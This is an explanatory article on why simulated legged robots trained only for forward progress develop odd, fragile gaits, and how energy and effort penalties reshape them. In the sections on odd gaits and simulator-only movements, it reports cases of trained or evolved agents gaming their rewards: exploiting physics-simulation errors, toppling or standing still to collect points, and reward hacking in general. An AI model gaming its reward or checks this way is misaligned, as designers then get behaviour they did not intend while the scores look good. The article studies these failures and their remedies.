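# Why rewarding forward progress alone produces bizarre gaits, and what energy costs fix

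## Learning to walk in simulation

Legged locomotion is a standard problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Roboticists use reinforcement learning to train controllers for two- and four-legged robots. Animators use it to make characters that move under simulated physics instead of replaying recorded motion. Both groups do most of the training in a physics simulator, where a body can fall repeatedly without damage.

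The easiest thing to score in a simulated walker is its forward speed. Rewarding speed alone often produces a body that gets from one place to another, but frequently with a gait that no animal uses, such as flailing, hopping, leaning, or tapping the ground very fast with its feet. Yu, Turk and Liu (2018), in *Learning Symmetric and Low-Energy Locomotion*, observed that the resulting motions usually "look nothing like a real runner". Subtracting a penalty for energy use from the score often makes the movement look much more like an animal's. Why does rewarding progress allow such strange movement? And does an energy penalty generally steer trained systems toward what their designers had in mind, or does it work for legs because of particular facts about legs?

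### How a simulated robot learns

The A1 is a four-legged robot of about 12 kilograms, made by Unitree. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, trained a controller for it on a simulated copy. At each step the controller receives 30 numbers: the angle and speed of each of the 12 motorized joints, the roll and pitch of the trunk, and four on-off values for which feet are touching the ground. A separate module estimates conditions that the robot cannot sense directly, such as friction and payload. A small neural network takes these inputs and its own previous commands, and outputs a target angle for each joint. A simple feedback rule then converts the gap between the target and actual angles into a torque, the turning force the motor applies. The cycle repeats 100 times a second.

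The policy is the learned rule that maps what the body senses to what its motors do. Its details vary by project. In Yu and colleagues' work, it outputs torques directly, about 33 times a second, while the simulator updates the physics 500 times a second.

After every time step, the simulator returns a single number, the reward. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives*, write that an engineer usually chooses several terms, such as the error in forward speed, the size of the joint torques or the abruptness of the commands, then multiplies each by a weight and adds them up. They concede that there are no general rules for choosing the terms. A progress reward grows with forward speed or distance and includes little or nothing about how the body moves. *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (Heess, TB and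 colleagues, 2017) gives a typical example. Its simulated humanoid earned a reward mainly proportional to its forward velocity, plus a constant for every time step on which it had not fallen, minus small amounts for torque and for straying from the middle of the track. No term specified the order of the footfalls or what the arms should do.

Training does not maximize the reward of each step by itself. It raises the expected discounted sum of rewards over a whole run,

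J(π) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + γ³ r₃ + … ]

where π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, the discount factor, is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The E stands for an average over chance, since the policy's commands contain some random variation during training and the simulator varies things like friction and motor strength. Fu and colleagues set γ to 0.998. At 100 steps a second, a reward one second away then counts for about 82 percent of an immediate one, and a reward ten seconds away for about 14 percent. So a lunge that gains speed now and ends in a fall two seconds later is usually a bad bargain: the fall stops the run and forfeits all the reward that would have followed.

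The policy begins as a network with random weights, and the body soon collapses. Policy-gradient methods improve the policy by running it many times, checking which commands led to more reward than expected, and adjusting the weights to make those commands more likely in similar situations. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), discourages updates that change the policy too much. Ha and colleagues describe PPO as particularly popular for legged robots, and *GPO* (2026), which proposes a change to PPO, still treats it as the standard.

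Schulman and colleagues also ran an ablation, removing the limit on updates while keeping the rest of the method, to measure what the limit contributes. They used seven simulated robotics tasks and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The method averaged 0.82 with its limit at the best setting and −0.39 without it. The negative average is largely due to one task, on which the version without the limit did far worse than a random policy.

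Each of those averages covers three training runs per task, each with a different seed. A seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, so it determines a run's random choices, including the network's initial weights. Runs that differ only in their seed can end in different gaits. A quadruped that Yu and colleagues trained to run at 7 metres per second learned to trot from some seeds and to gallop from others. Heess and colleagues found large differences between seeds for the humanoid. Some came with differences in learning speed or final reward, which suggests that the weaker runs had got stuck on a mediocre solution. In other cases the gaits differed but neither scored clearly better. One good-looking video is therefore weak evidence that a certain reward produces a certain gait, and anyone making that claim needs to show it over several seeds.

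Fu and colleagues trained a policy on 1.5 billion simulated time steps. A real A1 would have to walk and fall nonstop for almost six months to get that much practice, but a desktop computer with one graphics processor simulated it in about a day.

### More joints than the task needs

A simulator models a body as rigid links connected by joints, with motors at the joints and a rule for what happens when a foot meets the ground. The contact rule is the difficult part. Some early simulators modelled contact with springs and dampers, which let the feet sink into the floor unless the springs were very stiff and the time steps very short. Most current ones, according to Ha and colleagues, compute contact between rigid surfaces and limit how much sideways force friction can supply. With either method, the policy practises only on simulated ground, so a gait that earns a high reward there may depend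 on some quirk that a real floor does not share.

A body's degrees of freedom are the independent ways it can move. The A1 has 18. Twelve belong to its motorized joints, and the other six are the position and orientation of its trunk. No motor drives the trunk directly, so the robot has to push against the ground with its feet to move it forward. The humanoid of Heess and colleagues has 28 degrees of freedom and 21 motorized joints. A human has far more, with roughly 100 mechanical degrees of freedom and about 600 muscles, according to *Coordinative structures as scale-free networks*.

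A progress reward depends mostly on forward speed. Suppose that each of the humanoid's 21 motors could only push one way, push the other way, or rest. That would still allow more than ten billion different commands at a single instant, and the policy issues a new command many times a second. Many of the possible sequences end in a fall, but the others include many ways to cover the same distance in the same time, with the arms up or down, the trunk upright or tipped forward, and the steps long or short.

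The physiologist Nikolai Bernstein noticed the same surplus in living bodies, and movement researchers call it the degrees-of-freedom problem. *Choosing Actions* illustrates it with the task of pressing a lift button. Eight numbers describe the task: three for the button's position, three for its orientation, one for its width and one for the force needed to press it. The upper arm and forearm alone have five degrees of freedom, and the finger joints, spine, hips, knees and ankles add more. *Movements that are Both Variable and Optimal* points out that people who repeat a task follow a somewhat different path each time.

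The task alone does not determine which movement the body makes. In animals, saving effort is one plausible deciding factor. The gait of a policy trained only for forward progress may depend on little more than the random seed used in training.

### Describing a gait

A gait is a repeating pattern of footfalls, and a stride is one full repetition. Research on learned locomotion often uses six names for the gaits of four-legged animals. The definitions below follow *Linking Gait Dynamics to Mechanical Cost of Legged Locomotion* (Lee and Harris, 2018).

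| Gait | How the feet land | Where it is common |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | One at a time, evenly spaced: left hind, left fore, right hind, right fore | Slow speeds, most quadrupeds |
| Trot | In diagonal pairs: left hind with right fore, then right hind with left fore | Intermediate speeds, most quadrupeds |
| Pace | In pairs on the same side: both left feet, then both right feet | Camels, some dogs and horses |
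| Gallop | Hind feet one shortly after the other, then fore feet likewise | High speeds, most mammals above about five kilograms |
| Bound | Both hind feet together, then both fore feet together | Deer, antelope, goats and sheep, for display or on steep ground |
| Pronk | All four feet together | The same animals, in the same situations |

In the walk, trot and pace, the left and right foot of each pair land half a stride apart. The three gaits differ in the share of the stride that passes between a hind foot landing and the forefoot on the same side landing. *Work minimization accounts for footfall phasing in slow quadrupedal gaits* gives this share as 25 percent for a typical walking horse, 50 percent for a trot and 0 for a pace. Gait names do not always fit robots well. Fu and colleagues call the fastest gait of their A1 a bounce and liken it to a gallop, but all four feet land at nearly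 the same moment, which makes it closer to a pronk by the definitions above.

Biomechanists distinguish human walking from running by the duty factor, the fraction of the stride during which a given foot is on the ground, because the feet alternate in both gaits. Above 0.5, both feet are on the ground at the same time for part of the stride, and the person is walking; below 0.5, both feet are sometimes in the air, and the person is running. A walking horse has a duty factor of 0.60 to 0.70, according to *The Characteristics, Distribution, Function, and Origin of Alternative Lateral Horse Gaits*. A four-legged animal can have a duty factor below 0.5 without ever leaving the ground, because its feet can touch down at different times. The rats in *Spinal control of locomotion before and after spinal cord injury* galloped at a duty factor of about 0.40 and always had at least one foot down.

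The cost of transport is the energy a body uses to travel one unit of distance, usually divided by the body's weight. This gives a number without units, so researchers can compare a small robot with a horse. The value depends heavily on which energy they count. Lee and Harris give a total cost of transport of about 0.41 for a person walking slowly, at 1 metre per second, which is roughly 280 joules per metre for someone who weighs 70 kilograms. The mechanical work of moving the body's centre of mass accounts for only about 0.05 of the 0.41. Muscles waste much of the energy they consume, and some of the rest goes into swinging the limbs and into muscles that pull against each other. Cornell Ranger, a very economical two-legged robot that walks at 0.6 metres per second, has a total of about 0.11, excluding its control electronics, and about 0.08 for mechanical work. The robot is therefore much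 more economical than a person in total energy but less economical in mechanical work.

Speeds need a common scale too, since a pace that is a stroll for a horse would have a mouse galloping. The Froude number supplies one:

Fr = v² / (g h)

Here v is the speed, g is the acceleration of gravity (9.81 metres per second squared) and h is the height of the hip above the ground. The A1, trotting at 0.914 metres per second with its hips about 0.27 metres up, has a Froude number of 0.914² / (9.81 × 0.27), or about 0.32. A person with legs 0.9 metres long reaches the same value at about 1.7 metres per second, a brisk walk.

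In walking, the body travels along an arc over the planted foot, and gravity must provide the force that keeps it on that arc. At a Froude number of 1, the required force equals the body's weight, so the body would leave the ground at any higher speed. For an average adult, that limit is about 10 kilometres per hour. *Human Locomotion in Hypogravity* (Lacquaniti, Ivanenko and colleagues, 2017) places the change from walking to running lower, at a Froude number of about 0.5, or 7 to 8 kilometres per hour.

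Animals of similar build but different size tend to use the same gait at the same Froude number, so it is a reasonable way to compare a knee-high robot with a sheep. It is a rougher guide to fast running, where the springiness of tendons matters, because the formula has no term for it. Equal Froude numbers also imply that speeds should rise steadily with body size, but the top speeds of real animals do not, as *Dynamic similarity and the peculiar allometry of maximum running speed* discusses.

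## Why a reward for forward progress yields odd and fragile gaits

In 2017, researchers who wanted a simulated body to jump or crouch usually wrote reward terms for those skills, and a slight change to the terms could ruin the result. Heess and colleagues at DeepMind deliberately kept their reward simple to see whether such skills would appear without special terms if the body had to move forward over varied ground. They largely did. A two-legged walker learned to jump over hurdles nearly as tall as itself and to crouch under platforms, and a humanoid learned to cross gaps and weave between walls. But the humanoid also tended to settle into what the paper calls "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory gaits". In *Producing flexible behaviours in simulated environments*, a summary for general readers, Heess, Merel and Wang (2017) wrote that such movements "often do not look human-like".

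Both results are possible because the reward leaves some movements unspecified. An agent can learn to jump without a reward term for jumping, and it can move its arms in any way when no term covers them.

### Three "simple" rewards

The experiments used three bodies: a planar walker, which lives in a vertical plane and cannot fall sideways, with six motors; a quadruped with eight; and the humanoid with 21. These were their rewards at each time step:

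- Planar walker: r = 10v + 0.5n − |h − 1.2| − 0.1‖u‖², minus a further 10 if h < 0.3
- Quadruped: r = v + 0.05n − 0.01‖u‖²
- Humanoid: r = min(v, 4) − 0.005(v² + w²) − 0.05y² − 0.02‖u‖² + 0.02

Here v is forward speed in metres per second and w is sideways speed. The torso's uprightness is n, from 1 (upright) to −1 (upside down), h is its height above the feet, and y is the distance from the middle of the track. The humanoid's reward has an adjustable speed cap, usually set to 4, so running faster than 4 metres per second earns nothing extra. The term ‖u‖² is the sum of the squares of all the motor commands.

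None of the formulas has a term for footfall order or stride length. The planar walker's does include posture, with the torso upright and about 1.2 metres above the feet. The humanoid's has no posture term, although a run ended if its head came too low. That difference, along with the humanoid's larger number of joints, may partly explain why its gaits varied so much more than those of the other two bodies.

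All three formulas also subtract a penalty based on ‖u‖². Even the best-known demonstration of learning from forward progress therefore included a small penalty on torque, and it still produced odd gaits.

### Many gaits earn the same reward

If two humanoids run down the middle of the track at the same speed, with equally large motor commands, they earn the same reward however they hold their arms. Some designers of test tasks openly accept that different gaits can earn the same reward. In *DeepMind Control Suite*, a widely used set of simulated bodies and tasks, Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018) mention running backwards and sideways as possible solutions for their humanoid.

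The most direct evidence that such ties matter is recent. Xing, Ree and Plancher (2026), in *MPC-Injection*, trained a planar walker with a reward that depended only on the speed of its torso:

R = (5c + 1) / 6

where c is the torso's speed divided by the commanded speed, limited to the range from 0 to 1. A walker that stands still earns one sixth of a point per step. Any movement that reaches the commanded speed earns a full point, which is the maximum. With this reward the walker learned to scoot, dragging the top of its torso along the ground.

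They then repeated the training with the same reward and changed only the experience the algorithm learned from. A quarter of it now came from a model predictive controller, a conventional program that chooses each command by simulating the next fraction of a second and minimizing its own cost function. That function included torso height, orientation and control effort, so the controller walked upright. This gave the learning algorithm data on what happens to a body that is already up and stepping, which a scooting walker rarely collects, but the algorithm did not copy the controller's commands. In all five runs with each of two learning algorithms, the walker ended with an upright gait and regular alternating steps. It earned about the same total reward as it had by scooting, so no one could have told from the reward curves alone which gait a run had learned.

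Xing and colleagues found the same pattern on a simulated Go2, a four-legged robot made by Unitree. The reward had one term for matching a commanded velocity and another for moving forward, but no penalty for effort. The robot learned to vibrate its legs, which kept it near the target speed with irregular footfalls. When a quarter of the data came from a trotting controller, it trotted in all five runs, again for similar reward. When the data came from a bounding controller instead, it bounded. They also tried a three-legged running figure. With the speed reward alone, it learned to walk on two legs and left the front one unused.

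In these tasks, the states that the body happened to visit during training, rather than the reward, seem to have determined the gait.

### Speed pays and torque is nearly free

A penalty on effort should help here, since two gaits of equal speed rarely need equally large commands. All three rewards used by Heess and colleagues included one, but it had little effect because it was small relative to the reward for speed.

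The comparison depends on how large a motor command can be, which the 2017 paper does not state. Tassa and colleagues' *DeepMind Control Suite*, which shares four authors with that paper and contains closely related walkers, restricts each command to the range from −1 to 1. If the same range applies here, a body that drives every motor at full strength has a ‖u‖² equal to its number of motors.

| Body | Cost per step of full torque in every motor | Extra speed that repays it |
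|---|---|---|
| Planar walker | 0.1 × 6 = 0.60 | 0.06 m/s |
| Quadruped | 0.01 × 8 = 0.08 | 0.08 m/s |
| Humanoid | 0.02 × 21 = 0.42 | About 0.43 m/s, below the 4 m/s cap |

The planar walker could thus run all six motors at full effort constantly and make up the lost reward by moving six centimetres per second faster. At 2 metres per second it receives about 20 points a step for its speed, and maximum effort subtracts 3 percent of that.

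Every plausible gait uses some torque, and the penalty matters even less when the choice is between a wasteful gait and a more efficient one. Suppose one gait holds every motor of the planar walker at 70 percent of full command and another holds them at 50 percent. The second gait loses 0.144 fewer points per step to the penalty, but it earns less reward overall if it is more than 1.4 centimetres per second slower.

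This calculation depends heavily on the assumed range. Because the penalty grows with the square of the command, a range ten times wider would make the penalty for full torque a hundred times larger, which would far outweigh what the planar walker gains from it. The paper describes the torque penalty as small, which fits only the narrow range.

Once the humanoid reaches 4 metres per second, more speed earns nothing, and lowering torque is one of the few ways left to increase its reward. At that speed, in the middle of the track, it earns 3.94 points per step with no torque and 3.52 with full torque in all 21 motors. That 11 percent difference matters, but a fall loses far more reward because it ends the run. Without discounting of later rewards, a humanoid that stiffens every joint to the maximum earns more in total if this lengthens its run by 12 percent. A tense, wasteful gait that rarely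 falls can therefore beat a relaxed one that falls slightly more often. Early in training, when every gait falls often, the wasteful gait probably has the advantage.

### Training settles for the gait it finds first

Even a reward that ranks gaits correctly only helps if training reaches the better ones. Policy-gradient methods improve a policy through many small changes, so they can get stuck at a local optimum, where every small change makes the policy worse even though a very different policy would score higher. A body that has learned to hop on one leg may get stuck this way, because to start walking it would have to pass through clumsy half-hopping that earns less reward than a competent hop.

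*Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) includes a video of the half-cheetah, a two-dimensional running figure with one front leg and one back leg, moving along on its back. Irpan guessed at how it learned to do this. Random commands at the start of training sometimes made the figure topple forward, which earned more reward than standing still, so toppling became a habit. One hard push during the topple then turned it into a backflip, which earned slightly more. A figure that ends every flip on its back can learn either to right itself and run or to wriggle forward from where it lies, and wriggling is probably easier to find. The video comes from a single run, and Irpan made clear that the story is a reconstruction. Still, each step in it earns a little more reward than the one before, and these methods learn through such small improvements.

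The standard half-cheetah task penalises effort, although Irpan described its reward as the half-cheetah's velocity. According to *Introspective Experience Replay* (2022), the reward is forward speed minus 0.1 times the sum of squared commands. Commands range from −1 to 1, so full torque in all six motors lowers the reward by 0.6 points, and the half-cheetah must move 0.6 metres per second faster to offset that. Relative to speed, this torque penalty is ten times as large as the planar walker's. But the penalty is the same whether the figure is on its back or on its feet. Flipping over doesn't end the run in the standard version either, as *SafeExplorer* (2026) points out in explaining why its experiments needed their own fall test. *FlowOpt Policy* (2026) addresses the same gap by penalising flipping and a low torso.

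Odd gaits appeared in several runs when Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) trained a simulated humanoid from 100 different seeds, so they were not one run's bad luck. The gaits reported in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* included hopping on one leg, walking backwards, and moving along in a swirl. They turned up on the seeds where training was slow, which fits the idea that the search was caught in a poor region. The training method was simple. It nudges the policy's weights in random directions, measures the reward from each nudge, and moves the weights toward the nudges that did well. The policy was a linear map from sensor readings to commands. Since the experiment used neither a neural network nor a policy-gradient method, the odd gaits cannot be a quirk of those tools.

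The humanoid's standard reward in that study included a small penalty for the size of the commands and a bonus of 5 points for every timestep without a fall. The bonus created its own local optimum. A humanoid that stands still for all 1,000 timesteps collects nearly 5,000 points, and any attempt to walk risks a fall that forfeits most of them. Mania and colleagues found that their method produced humanoids that stood still, so they removed the bonus during training. They also noted that one earlier paper had used 2,500 points as its threshold for success, which the humanoid can reach by standing still.

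Heess and colleagues found that their humanoid's gait differed between seeds, probably sometimes because a run settled in a local optimum with a lower score and sometimes because different gaits scored equally well. The outcome also depended on the learning algorithm, the style of exploration, the initial weights and the rule for ending a run. They tried one rule based on the distance from head to feet and another based on the distance from head to ground. Odd gaits were not inevitable, since on every terrain they also obtained several humanoids that scored well and moved pleasingly.

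If two gaits earn the same reward, a small extra term in the reward can separate them. If a body is stuck on its back, the same term may do nothing, because the better gait already earned more and training never found it. Irpan thought this second kind of failure was much more common than reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designer did not intend, but this was a practitioner's impression and he did not count cases. The scooting walker does not fit neatly into either category, since scooting earned about as much reward as walking.

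### Movements that only a simulator allows

In 1994 the computer artist Karl Sims bred simulated creatures made of jointed blocks. Over many generations, the computer copied the highest-scoring creatures with random changes to both body and controller, rather than training one policy. A creature's score was its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, with no penalty for effort. Sims hoped for limbs or snake-like crawling, but the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over, and some added a somersault to travel further. He stopped this by letting each creature settle before scoring began, so it could not gain from its starting height. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects accounts of this and dozens of similar projects from the researchers involved.

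A tall tower would fall over in a real laboratory too. An energy cost would not have helped, since toppling takes hardly any energy. Changing the score can also replace one loophole with another. When Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump, he first scored the greatest height of the centre of gravity, and sometimes got tall towers that never moved. He then scored how far the block that had been lowest at the start rose from the ground. Some of the resulting creatures were long poles topped by heavy blocks. They toppled head first, which swung their feet into the air.

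Other creatures depended on errors in the simulation. A simulator advances time in short steps and estimates where everything will be at the end of each. The simulator for Sims's first swimming creatures used the crudest method of estimation, which was accurate enough for ordinary movement but not for very fast movement. Creatures that rapidly twitched small body parts gained energy from the accumulated errors and swam at impossible speeds. The soft-bodied robots of Nick Cheney and his co-workers also benefited from simulation errors. Their simulator saved computing time by taking longer steps for bodies with fewer cells. Bodies shrank to a few cells, and the steps became so long that the lowest cells sank into the floor before the program registered a collision. The program then pushed them out with a strong upward force. By repeating this cycle, the robots vibrated across the ground.

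These are anecdotes that Lehman and colleagues selected from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so they show that such things happen and how, but not how often. Simulator builders, however, treat the problem as routine. Tassa and colleagues write that learning systems are good at finding instabilities in simulated physics. They ran a variety of learning algorithms against every task and revised the task until they saw no more exploits. Researchers were still taking precautions seven years later, when *Visual Imitation Enables Contextual Humanoid Control* (2025) included two reward penalties whose stated purpose is to discourage the exploitation of simulator physics.

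Even a simulator without bugs can permit movements that a real machine cannot make, because its motors may respond instantly and its joints may slam into their limits without damage. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) describes quadruped policies that drove joints to their limits for a single time step and scraped the robot's calves along the ground when walking backwards, until the designers added penalties for both. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2025) attributes the poor transfer of simulation-trained policies mainly to real motor behaviour and communication delays, and also to errors in modelling ground contact. In *Synergistic Action and Style Priors for Learning Legged Locomotion* (2024), a policy that controlled torque directly made the real robot vibrate at high frequency unless training had penalized abrupt changes of command.

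A gait that gets its speed from a flaw in the contact model is the clearest example of one that is both odd and fragile, because it stops working once the flaw is gone.

### Why small changes break these gaits

Most fragile gaits arise without such a flaw. Heess and colleagues suggested that learned walkers show a kind of overfitting, in which they fit their training conditions so closely that they do badly when those conditions change.

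A policy trained only on a perfectly flat floor has nothing from which to learn to lift its feet higher than that floor requires. A foot that clears the ground by a few millimetres earns as much reward as one that clears it by five centimetres, and may need slightly less torque, but on gravel the low foot catches at once. Designers often add a reward for this margin by hand. The reward in *Isaac Sim-to-Real* gives heavy weights to foot clearance and time in the air so that the feet leave the ground properly. For the same reason, a policy cannot learn to keep its grip on a slippery floor or recover from a stumble if these never occur in training.

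Gaits that all succeed at one task can differ in how well they suit the next. *Learning and Transfer of Modulated Locomotor Controllers* (2016) trained an earlier humanoid from the same laboratory to walk in a straight line and in circles. The humanoid was rewarded for speed up to 2.5 metres per second and for staying upright, minus a small control penalty. Several runs learned to walk well, with somewhat different gaits. The researchers then froze each learned walker and trained a second controller on top of it to steer through slalom gates. Some walkers were much better suited to this than others, which the researchers found unsurprising given how few constraints the walking task had imposed on such a complex body.

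Heess and colleagues proposed making the terrain harder and leaving the reward unchanged. Their program built a new course for each run out of hurdles, gaps, slalom walls, platforms, and uneven terrain with ramps and hills, and the body received measurements of the terrain ahead. The researchers reasoned that variety would widen the gap in reward between sturdy gaits and ones that worked by luck. A gait that trips over the first hurdle, for example, would earn less than a sturdier one, even if the two earned the same reward on a flat floor.

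A walker that faces only very tall hurdles almost never clears one by accident, so it gets no reward to learn from. The researchers compared courses that mixed low and high hurdles at random with courses on which the hurdles gradually grew taller. The second kind is a curriculum, which starts with an easier task and moves toward the real one. The walker trained on it improved faster on both easy and hard test courses, though the comparison shows one representative walker of each kind.

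The researchers tested robustness by training planar walkers and quadrupeds on either flat ground or hurdles, then changing things the policies could not observe: surface friction, rubble underfoot, motor strength, and the slope of the ground. The policies trained on hurdles tended to keep more of their reward, with a notable advantage in some conditions. The researchers describe this only as a trend, and it should not be read as more than that, because they tested representative policies rather than averaging over many seeds, and results in this field vary greatly between seeds. Some of the benefit may also come directly from practice, since a walker that has learned to lift its legs over hurdles should cope better with rubble. Better performance with weakened motors or on a slope would be stronger evidence of general robustness, because training on hurdles does not involve those changes.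 The humanoid was not part of this comparison. The researchers sent it over see-saws and shoved its torso at random, and judged by eye that it was moderately robust.

Each body had the same reward on flat ground as on hurdles, so the test cannot show that progress rewards make gaits fragile. If anything, it suggests that narrow training makes them fragile and that varied training can reduce the fragility without any change to the reward. Varied training did not remove the odd looks, since the humanoids with the unsatisfactory gaits had also trained on varied terrain. A gait can be both strange and sturdy, so evidence that a method makes movement look natural does not by itself show that it makes movement reliable.

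Roboticists have since made this kind of variety standard by randomly varying friction, mass, motor properties and the like during training, a practice known as domain randomization. According to the review *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026), the resulting policy is an average solution that copes with many conditions but is not ideal for the particular robot it ends up on.

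### Progress rewards in 2025 and 2026

The scooting walker and vibrating Go2 of Xing and colleagues suggest that the problem has persisted since 2017, despite faster simulators and larger training runs. The evidence is good but limited. The experiments used several seeds and, on the walker, two learning algorithms, and an alternative gait earned about the same under an identical reward. But none of the algorithms was PPO, the usual choice for legged robots, and the training was short. The Go2 trained for 1 million simulated steps, whereas Fu and colleagues trained the A1 for 1.5 billion. A longer run might have found something better than vibration, though the reward did little to encourage it.

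Other recent work supports this, though none of it isolates a progress reward as cleanly. *Versatile Loco-Manipulation through Flexible Interlimb Coordination* (2025) reports an ablation on a legged robot that can also walk on three legs while using the fourth to handle objects. Removing the reward term that regularizes its gait, with the other rewards unchanged, made the gait both odd and fragile. The robot bounced repetitively on four legs and on three, and it kept falling when it had to follow a diamond-shaped path.

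*Walking, Rolling, and Beyond* (2025) reports stranger results from a robot modelled on TARS, the slab-shaped machine in the film *Interstellar*. Its designers tried to make it roll like a wheel by adjusting the reward. When the reward for heading toward the goal dominated, the robot learned a twisting, frog-like hop. They had also added a reward for angular velocity, because a rolling body spins, but when that term dominated, the robot rocked back and forth on the spot. It rolled only after they locked its outer joints into the shape of a wheel.

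The problems reported in humanoid robots are milder. *Gait-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Phase Curriculum for Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) notes that learned gaits often look too crouched or waste energy, even when they are stable.

Most robots that walk well today do not learn from progress alone, so we can infer little from their good gaits about what a progress reward would produce. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* describes extensive reward shaping, the addition of hand-tuned terms for particular features of a movement, as often necessary for legged locomotion. Xing and colleagues, for example, trained their comparison policy for the Go2 with a reward of 21 terms. One rewarded the feet for touching the ground in diagonal pairs on a fixed rhythm, and another penalized standing on any other pair, so the reward largely specified the trot. Other terms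 covered body height, foot clearance, slipping, hard landings, joint acceleration and abrupt changes of command. None of the 21 penalized torque or power. In simulation the resulting policy trotted, but it used larger torques on average than the policy trained on data from the controller, whose cost function did penalize torque.

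## How effort is measured and how a penalty changes the best gait

An energy penalty is a single term, compared with the 21 in the Go2's reward, and it doesn't specify footfalls or posture. It lowers every gait's reward according to the effort the gait takes. The designer chooses a formula for effort and a penalty weight, λ, which sets how much reward each unit of effort removes. The formula deserves as much care as the weight, because several different quantities are called energy, and they sometimes rank the same two movements in opposite order.

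### Measuring the effort of motors

At every time step a simulator provides the torque τ and the rotation speed ω of each joint. Costs for motor-driven bodies mostly combine them in one of five ways, where Σ means a sum over the joints:

- Squared torque: Σ τ²
- Signed mechanical power: Σ τω
- Positive mechanical power: Σ max(0, τω)
- Absolute mechanical power: Σ |τω|
- Electrical power: Σ max(0, τω + cτ²)

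Squared torque tracks the heat that an electric motor loses, although it is not itself an energy. The motor's torque is proportional to its current, and the resistance of the windings turns current into heat at a rate proportional to the current squared. The constant c in the last formula converts squared torque into that rate. It differs between motors, so *Optimal Control of Legged-Robots Subject to Friction Cone Constraints* (2022) gives each joint's squared torque its own weight and notes that the unweighted sum has no clear physical meaning. Squaring favors spreading a load across joints, because 20 newton-metres in one joint count as 400, while 10 in each of two joints count as 200. Some rewards use the absolute value of the torque, Σ |τ|, which makes those two cases equal. Both versions favor straight legs, because the body's weight then passes close to the knees and supporting it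 takes little torque.

Mechanical power is positive when a motor drives a joint in the direction it is turning and negative when the motor brakes it. The table applies the five formulas to four invented situations. Every moving joint turns at 2 radians per second. Every working motor exerts 20 newton-metres of torque and c is 0.05, so each loses 20 watts as heat.

| Situation | Squared torque | Signed power | Positive power | Absolute power | Electrical power |
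|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One joint lifts the body | 400 | 40 W | 40 W | 40 W | 60 W |
| One joint holds a crouch | 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 W |
| One joint lowers the body | 400 | −40 W | 0 | 40 W | 0 |
| A hind leg pushes while a foreleg brakes | 800 | 0 | 40 W | 80 W | 60 W |

A robot holding a crouch uses no mechanical power by any of the three definitions, although its motors heat up and its battery drains. A penalty on mechanical power alone therefore gives an agent no incentive to straighten its legs when it pauses.

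Signed power is negative when a motor brakes, so braking lowers the measured effort. In the third row this turns the penalty into a bonus, and in the last row the foreleg's negative power cancels the hind leg's positive power. That would be fair if the braking motor could return all the energy it absorbs to the battery or pass it to the other motor. *The Geometry of Optimal Gaits for Inertia-dominated Kinematic Systems* (2021) points out that in most machines neither is possible without significant losses.

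An agent cannot collect this credit indefinitely on level ground. If a body ends a stride at the same height and speed at which it began, its mechanical energy is unchanged, so the net work of the motors must equal the energy lost to impacts, slipping and friction. In a steady gait, signed power therefore measures those losses. Penalizing it favors soft landings and feet that do not skid, but it largely leaves out the effort of swinging a limb out and stopping it again. Fu and colleagues used signed power for the A1, and without it their robot tapped its feet rapidly. Each tap loses some energy on impact, which may explain why the penalty was enough to discourage tapping, though it would be less effective against arms waving in the air.

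Absolute power has the opposite bias, because it counts braking as just as much effort as pushing. It also has a sharp corner at zero, which can cause problems for optimization programs. *Toward Efficient and Robust Biped Walking Optimization* (2018) rounds the corner by replacing |P| with √(P² + 0.01). Positive power is halfway between the signed and absolute versions. *Hybrid Zero Dynamics Control for Bipedal Walking with a Non-Instantaneous Double Support* (2023) uses positive power under the explicit assumptions that the motors lose negligible heat and cannot recover braking energy.

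The electrical formula drops the first assumption. *A Versatile Co-Design Approach For Dynamic Legged Robots* (2021) uses a version that adds gear friction. The right balance between work and heat depends on the motors and their gearing, so *Ankle Torque During Mid-Stance Does Not Lower Energy Requirements of Steady Gaits* (2021) weights heat by α and work by 1 − α, and varies α from 0 to 1 to cover many possible machines.

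The choice of effort measure changes the resulting gait. *Comparison of Cost Functions for Electrically Driven Running Robots* (2012) optimized the running of a simulated one-legged hopper under five cost functions. The resulting motions added energy at different moments, and the best gear ratios differed by a factor of two. Cost functions based only on force suited the hopper poorly, and heat did not dominate its energy use, contrary to what the paper calls common belief. The hopper had very soft springs between its motors and joints, so the results could well differ for a robot with stiff legs.

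### Measuring the effort of muscles

A muscle consumes energy even when it holds still, so mechanical power is a poor guide to its effort. The usual alternative starts from activation, a, the fraction of a muscle's fibres that are active, from 0 to 1. The effort is then

Σ w aᵖ

where the sum runs over the muscles, w is a weight for each muscle and p is a chosen exponent. According to *A PRISMA systematic review through time on predictive musculoskeletal simulations*, this is the most common measure of effort in such simulations, at 43 percent of papers, narrowly ahead of modeled metabolic energy at 40 percent.

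The exponent p determines whether it is better to work one muscle hard or several gently. Suppose a movement requires either one muscle at an activation of 0.8 or two muscles at 0.5 each. With equal weights and p = 1, the single muscle has the lower penalty, at 0.8 against 1.0. With p = 2, the pair has the lower penalty, at 0.50 against 0.64, and with p = 3, the pair's penalty is less than half the single muscle's. As p grows without limit, the comparison depends only on the most active muscle in each option.

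Researchers call costs with high exponents and equal weights "fatigue-like" because a heavily loaded muscle tires first. They call costs with low exponents and weights proportional to muscle volume "effort-like" because these approximate the amount of active muscle. The review reports that when Ackermann and van den Bogert compared the two, the effort-like costs produced a walk with straighter legs and harder foot impacts.

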